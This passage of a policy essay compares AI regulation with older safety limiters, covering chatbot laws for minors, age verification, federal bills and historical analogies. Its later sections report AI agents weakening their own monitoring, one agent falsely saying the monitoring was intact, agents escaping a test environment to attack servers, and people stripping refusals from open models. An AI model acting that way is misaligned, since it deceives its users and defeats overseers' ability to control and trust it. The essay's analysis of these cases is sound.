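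California companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, or claiming to be conscious. New York's law, which Hochul signed on October 28, has no "reasonable measures" qualification. Its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. These include giving personal opinions, flattering the user, and using personal information the user shared more than twelve hours earlier. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

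Some of these limits will be hard to apply without also blocking acceptable replies. Most people agree that a chatbot should not tell a 13-year-old to hide a problem from her parents. But flattery is harder to define, and a tutoring program should be able to tell a student that an essay is good. Because the company risks a fine for too much praise but not for too little, it may train the chatbot to be cold with children.

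New York exempts chatbots for research or technical help only if they cannot respond on other subjects, so a general chatbot that a student uses for homework would probably not qualify. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warns that companies might withdraw educational tools, which would hurt students whose families cannot afford a tutor. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, argues that regulation is needed to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes him as saying, "We cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and tell them that lawmakers are not taking their children's safety seriously.

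#### Checking users' ages

Both laws also affect adults, because companies have to know which users are children. In California, companies must determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) explain that phones and app stores will pass on an age range that the user or a parent entered when setting up the account. For chatbots on the web, draft state rules would allow face scans or identity documents but not a user's own statement of age. New York will accept such a statement only from someone who claims to be a minor.

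An adult who refuses to prove her age, or whose age a face scan underestimates, will therefore get the limited version. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and the check is right for 95% of people. The company would correctly limit 95 minors and wrongly limit 45 adults, so about a third of the people it limited would be adults. The share of people wrongly limited is much lower than for limiters aimed at drunk driving or weapons, because minors are common. An adult can also correct the mistake by providing better proof, though she gives up some privacy.

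Some companies may prefer to exclude minors, and those companies would then be free from most of Adam's Law. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Excluding minors protects them from that company's chatbot but pushes some of them toward services that check ages less carefully.

### Two bills in Congress

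The most sweeping federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. Supporters of a ban fear that nobody could control a superintelligent system, in which case a limiter would come too late. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill's definitions would cover products already in use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban has become law, and a US ban alone would not stop developers in other countries.

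Anthropic has circulated a much milder bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would not need a license and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. A single national standard would spare developers from following different rules in each state, and Newsom made the same argument against a California speed limiter. But if the national standard is weak, replacing state laws could leave the public with less protection.

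### Who has to keep the limit working

Some product mandates apply only at the time of sale, like the 1974 interlock rule, while others continue afterward, like the rules on diesel emission controls. This distinction matters less for a hosted AI model because the developer still runs it. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment before any major change to a chatbot, and an independent audit every two years, starting by 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032, so many small companion apps probably won't need one before then.

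Open-weight models are closer to diesel pickups because users can remove the built-in limits, but no law bans the tampering. The EU exempts most open-source models from some paperwork, but the original developers of the most capable ones have the same safety duties as developers of closed models. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who alters a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who publish "uncensored" models would rarely take on those duties.

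The state chatbot laws apply to companies that provide a chatbot to users, and neither Adam's Law nor New York's law mentions open weights. The state laws plainly cover a website that runs an altered model for teenagers, but they would do little about a teenager who downloads the model and runs it at home, since no company is there to check his age or end the session after an hour.

Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content and barred people from maliciously removing them or supplying tools to do so. The labels are more like the tracking dots on printed pages than a limiter, but the ban on removal tools resembles the US rule against selling devices that defeat emission controls.

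### Would these rules last?

Large fleets that already used truck limiters supported requiring them, and some AI companies may likewise favor rules that match their existing practice. Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. A binding rule would stop rivals from saving money by testing less, but the current rules stop only some of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 3 × 10^24 calculations, below both the EU and California thresholds, although the EU can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. California would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

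Inspection is the weakest part of the American rules. An officer in Ontario can plug a reader into a truck to check its speed limiter, but California mostly relies on what AI companies send it. The EU can evaluate models itself, though it has yet to penalize anyone under these powers. US authorities have often relied on laws that are not specific to AI. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October under ordinary consumer protection laws for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults. The strongest federal response to a failed AI limiter was to use export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June.

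Laws that require testing and reporting don't directly block legitimate uses of AI, so few customers will complain to legislators about them, which makes the laws easier to keep in force. But a developer worried about fines may tighten its filters. If those filters block legitimate uses, users will probably blame the company rather than the law.

The public seems ready for some regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. This general support may not last once chatbots refuse to help people, just as support for speed assistance shrank when drivers considered a limiter in their own car. The rules for minors are easier to support because they mostly restrict someone other than the adults who vote for them. The California Senate gave Adam's Law final approval by 39 votes to 0. Public support will face a harder test in 2027,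 when adults have to prove their age to keep using the same chatbots without restrictions.

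## Whether AI is enough like a car or a printer for the comparison to hold

Many of the new AI laws call for developers to test a model and deal with what they find before releasing it, much as carmakers test brakes. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that nobody can rely on this approach for advanced AI. He thought it made sense for most technologies. A faulty brake line, for example, is little danger to the public until the car is on the road.

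One of his reasons is that tests of a finished AI system are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. He cites an experiment in which a researcher tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant in a separate environment. The organisms evolved to detect the test and stop reproducing during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

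Korzekwa also argued that AI can do harm while it is still in development. In 2023 this was mostly a prediction, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that hundreds of them coordinated an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would have come too late to prevent the attack.

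He acknowledged that product-style rules might help alongside other rules, especially early on. He argues mainly against relying on tests before release, which doesn't rule out limiters that also operate inside the developer's offices.

The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey is more hopeful. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, she thinks other technologies were just as uncertain when they were new, and the law coped. She gives much of the credit to product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. Product regulation is also adapting to software. The US Food and Drug Administration traditionally reviews a medical device before it goes on sale and again when the maker modifies it, which is impractical for AI that keeps changing. *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the agency is moving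 toward monitoring such devices in use.

### How researchers judge historical comparisons

In his RAND study, Vermeer compared AI with four earlier technologies. He asked whether each posed serious risks, had both peaceful and military uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and depended on physical things a government could control.

| Technology | Serious risks | Peaceful and military uses | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets |
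|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer says the best match depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on special hardware, nuclear controls are a useful model. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to industry bodies, as they did with the internet. The hardest case is AI that is both dangerous and cheap. For that case, he warns against copying the encryption controls and suggests looking at genetic engineering, where scientists in the 1970s paused risky experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.

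AI in late 2026 fits more than one of these descriptions. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of expensive chips, but anyone with a decent home computer can run a weaker open-weight model with its refusals removed.

The four criteria don't cover whether people will accept a control. The 1974 seat belt interlock would have scored well on them, since few companies made cars and every car was a physical object. Vermeer treats acceptance separately and considers it essential. Limits on encryption research worked for a while after the NSA began discussing them with academics in 1979, but broke down as businesses came to need encryption and felt shut out of the decisions.

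*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it helps to know why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. For example, inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software, so researchers have concentrated on AI chips. She also acknowledges that the method is limited because there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it under different policies.

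*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by AI law researcher Matthijs Maas, examines technologies that people delayed or never built. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. In England, investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas concludes that restraint is more common than people assume, but he expects it to be harder for AI. Earlier projects were easier to drop when they had a single owner and no profitable use along the way, while AI has many developers and is sold at every stage of development.

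These examples concern whole technologies, so they are more relevant to a ban on superintelligence than to a filter on a chatbot. Maas has since argued that no analogy for AI is strictly right or wrong and that lawmakers should choose theirs carefully, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*.

### When a single failure could be a disaster

Carsten and Tate predicted that a speed limiter with no override would prevent 37% of fatal crashes in Britain, which would be a great success even though the other 63% would still happen. A filter that stopped 37% of attempts to make a biological weapon would be much less reassuring.

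Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse an AI model and its limiter stops 90% of them, leaving 100. If each attempt is a scam that would cost someone $1,000, losses fall from $1 million to $100,000. But if any one success would be a disaster, a limiter that lets 100 attempts through offers little protection.

How little depends on what else stands in the attacker's way. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others:

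| Chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds | Chance of disaster, no limiter | Chance of disaster, limiter stops 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

The limiter is useless if everyone who gets past it succeeds, but if only one in 10,000 would succeed, it reduces the risk by nearly 90%, about as much as it reduces losses from scams. The lower rows are probably more realistic, because someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill. Better AI could remove some of those obstacles, though. Banknote detection benefits in the same way from the note's other defenses.

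But the attempts may not be independent. After a class break, all 1,000 attackers can use the same method, and the limiter might stop none of them.

Incident reports are also less useful against a sudden catastrophe. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for reporting harms so that regulators can respond, because even perfectly designed policies can't prevent every serious harm. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* points to aviation, where companies share anonymous incident reports through a research organization instead of handing them to competitors or regulators. Aviation companies can learn from each near miss. AI developers can likewise learn from scams and minor break-ins, but a disaster might come without any smaller incidents first.

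### Software copies freely

Disabling the governors on ten trucks means doing the job ten times, but a single altered AI model can serve any number of people. This is a difference between software and hardware more than between AI and older products, since one workaround could also serve many users of DVDs, drones or graphics cards. Sellers of software for altering diesel trucks must have slowed its spread by locking each copy to one truck, but people who remove refusals from AI models often publish the altered models for free.

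Bommasani and colleagues give an early example of how quickly software can spread beyond its author's control. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself onto 5–10% of them within a day, and he could not stop it. The internet's designers had built it for a small, trusted community. Better security was much harder to add later, and publishing an AI model's weights is even harder to correct.

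On this point, DVDs are a closer match for AI than nuclear weapons are. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

### Measuring speed and judging intent

A truck's governor needs only the truck's speed. ISA also needs the local limit and sometimes gets it wrong, but the correct limit is on a sign or in the law. An AI filter often has to predict what someone will do with the information. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a knife, whose safety depends on whether it is on a playground.

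The same model may help a lawyer, a nurse and a programmer, so testing the model alone can miss dangers that arise from a particular use. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* observes that many current measures focus on the model, through testing, filters and limits on access to its weights.

Older limiters don't judge intent. A speed governor slows a driver rushing to a hospital as well as one who is showing off, and a copier that detects banknotes blocks a teacher as well as a forger. An AI filter can work the same way on requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make, such as how to produce a nerve agent. It has much more trouble with questions that both attackers and defenders ask, such as how to find a flaw in a program, though unlike a copier it can take the whole conversation into account.

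### AI agents that weakened their own monitoring

A car does not try to disconnect its speed governor, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have done something close to this with their own limits.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had weakened the system that monitors them for misbehavior. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had left the monitoring in place. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

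OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Over-persistence explains the false denial less well, although an agent can misreport its work by mistake. Two cases in one company's systems can't show how common the behavior is.

The closest precedent for an over-persistent AI agent may be the factory worker who bypasses a machine guard to save time. The agent can bypass a limit without wanting to escape control, just as the worker doesn't have to want an accident. Removing the reason for the bypass may help in both cases. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer.

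The comparison with a worker also has limits. A supervisor can see that a worker has tied open a machine's guard, but an agent's changes may be buried in thousands of lines of code. Many copies of one model may also share the same bad habit. And monitoring may be getting harder. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for spotting misbehavior than that of its earlier models.

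### Monitoring, updates and delay

Developers of hosted AI can respond to failures in ways that carmakers could not in 1974, when fixing the seat belt interlock would have required mechanics to work on millions of cars. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

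But a developer can fix only what it notices. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. Anthropic found its cases by checking 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. Even when a monitor identifies a problem, the agent may already have completed the action, and stopping the agent doesn't undo it, according to OpenAI's customer guide *Misalignment monitoring*.

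Another reply to the pessimists is that few companies can train the strongest models, so one company's decision can delay a dangerous ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. "I think it is a good time to slow down," he said, in remarks Mowshowitz quoted. The decision was voluntary, like DJI's geofencing, and OpenAI could reverse it if a rival pulled ahead.

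A delay helps only if people use the time well, and it may be short. Hatz describes an argument by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the first atomic bomb project. Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite extreme secrecy, so Ord expects rival AI teams to stay close behind the leader. He therefore rejects plans to put off safety research until just before powerful AI arrives.

### The limiters that few people write about

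Any collection of limiters probably contains too many that caused trouble. The seat belt interlock led to angry letters, a vote in Congress and several studies. Far fewer people wrote about the trucking fleets that set their own limiters to save fuel. Maas finds a similar bias in the history of weapons, because people forget the ones that nobody built. Bommasani and colleagues write at length about tobacco, oil and internet security, but only briefly about seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules, which they count as successes. They explain that the successes took less space to describe, but a reader could still easily conclude that safety rules usually fail.

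Some failures also stay hidden. A trucker who has disguised his limiter has every reason to keep it secret, and Ontario discovered the practice only because officers stopped speeding trucks and checked them. AI companies choose which incidents to publish, apart from those the law requires them to report, so OpenAI's record may look worse than that of a company that discloses less.

For these reasons, counting famous cases can't show how often limiters succeed. Studies that compare similar people with and without a limiter, such as the Maryland trial of alcohol interlocks, are better evidence because their results don't depend on which limiters made the news. Few comparable studies of AI exist so far, and they mostly measure how users react to a refusal, not whether the refusal prevented harm.
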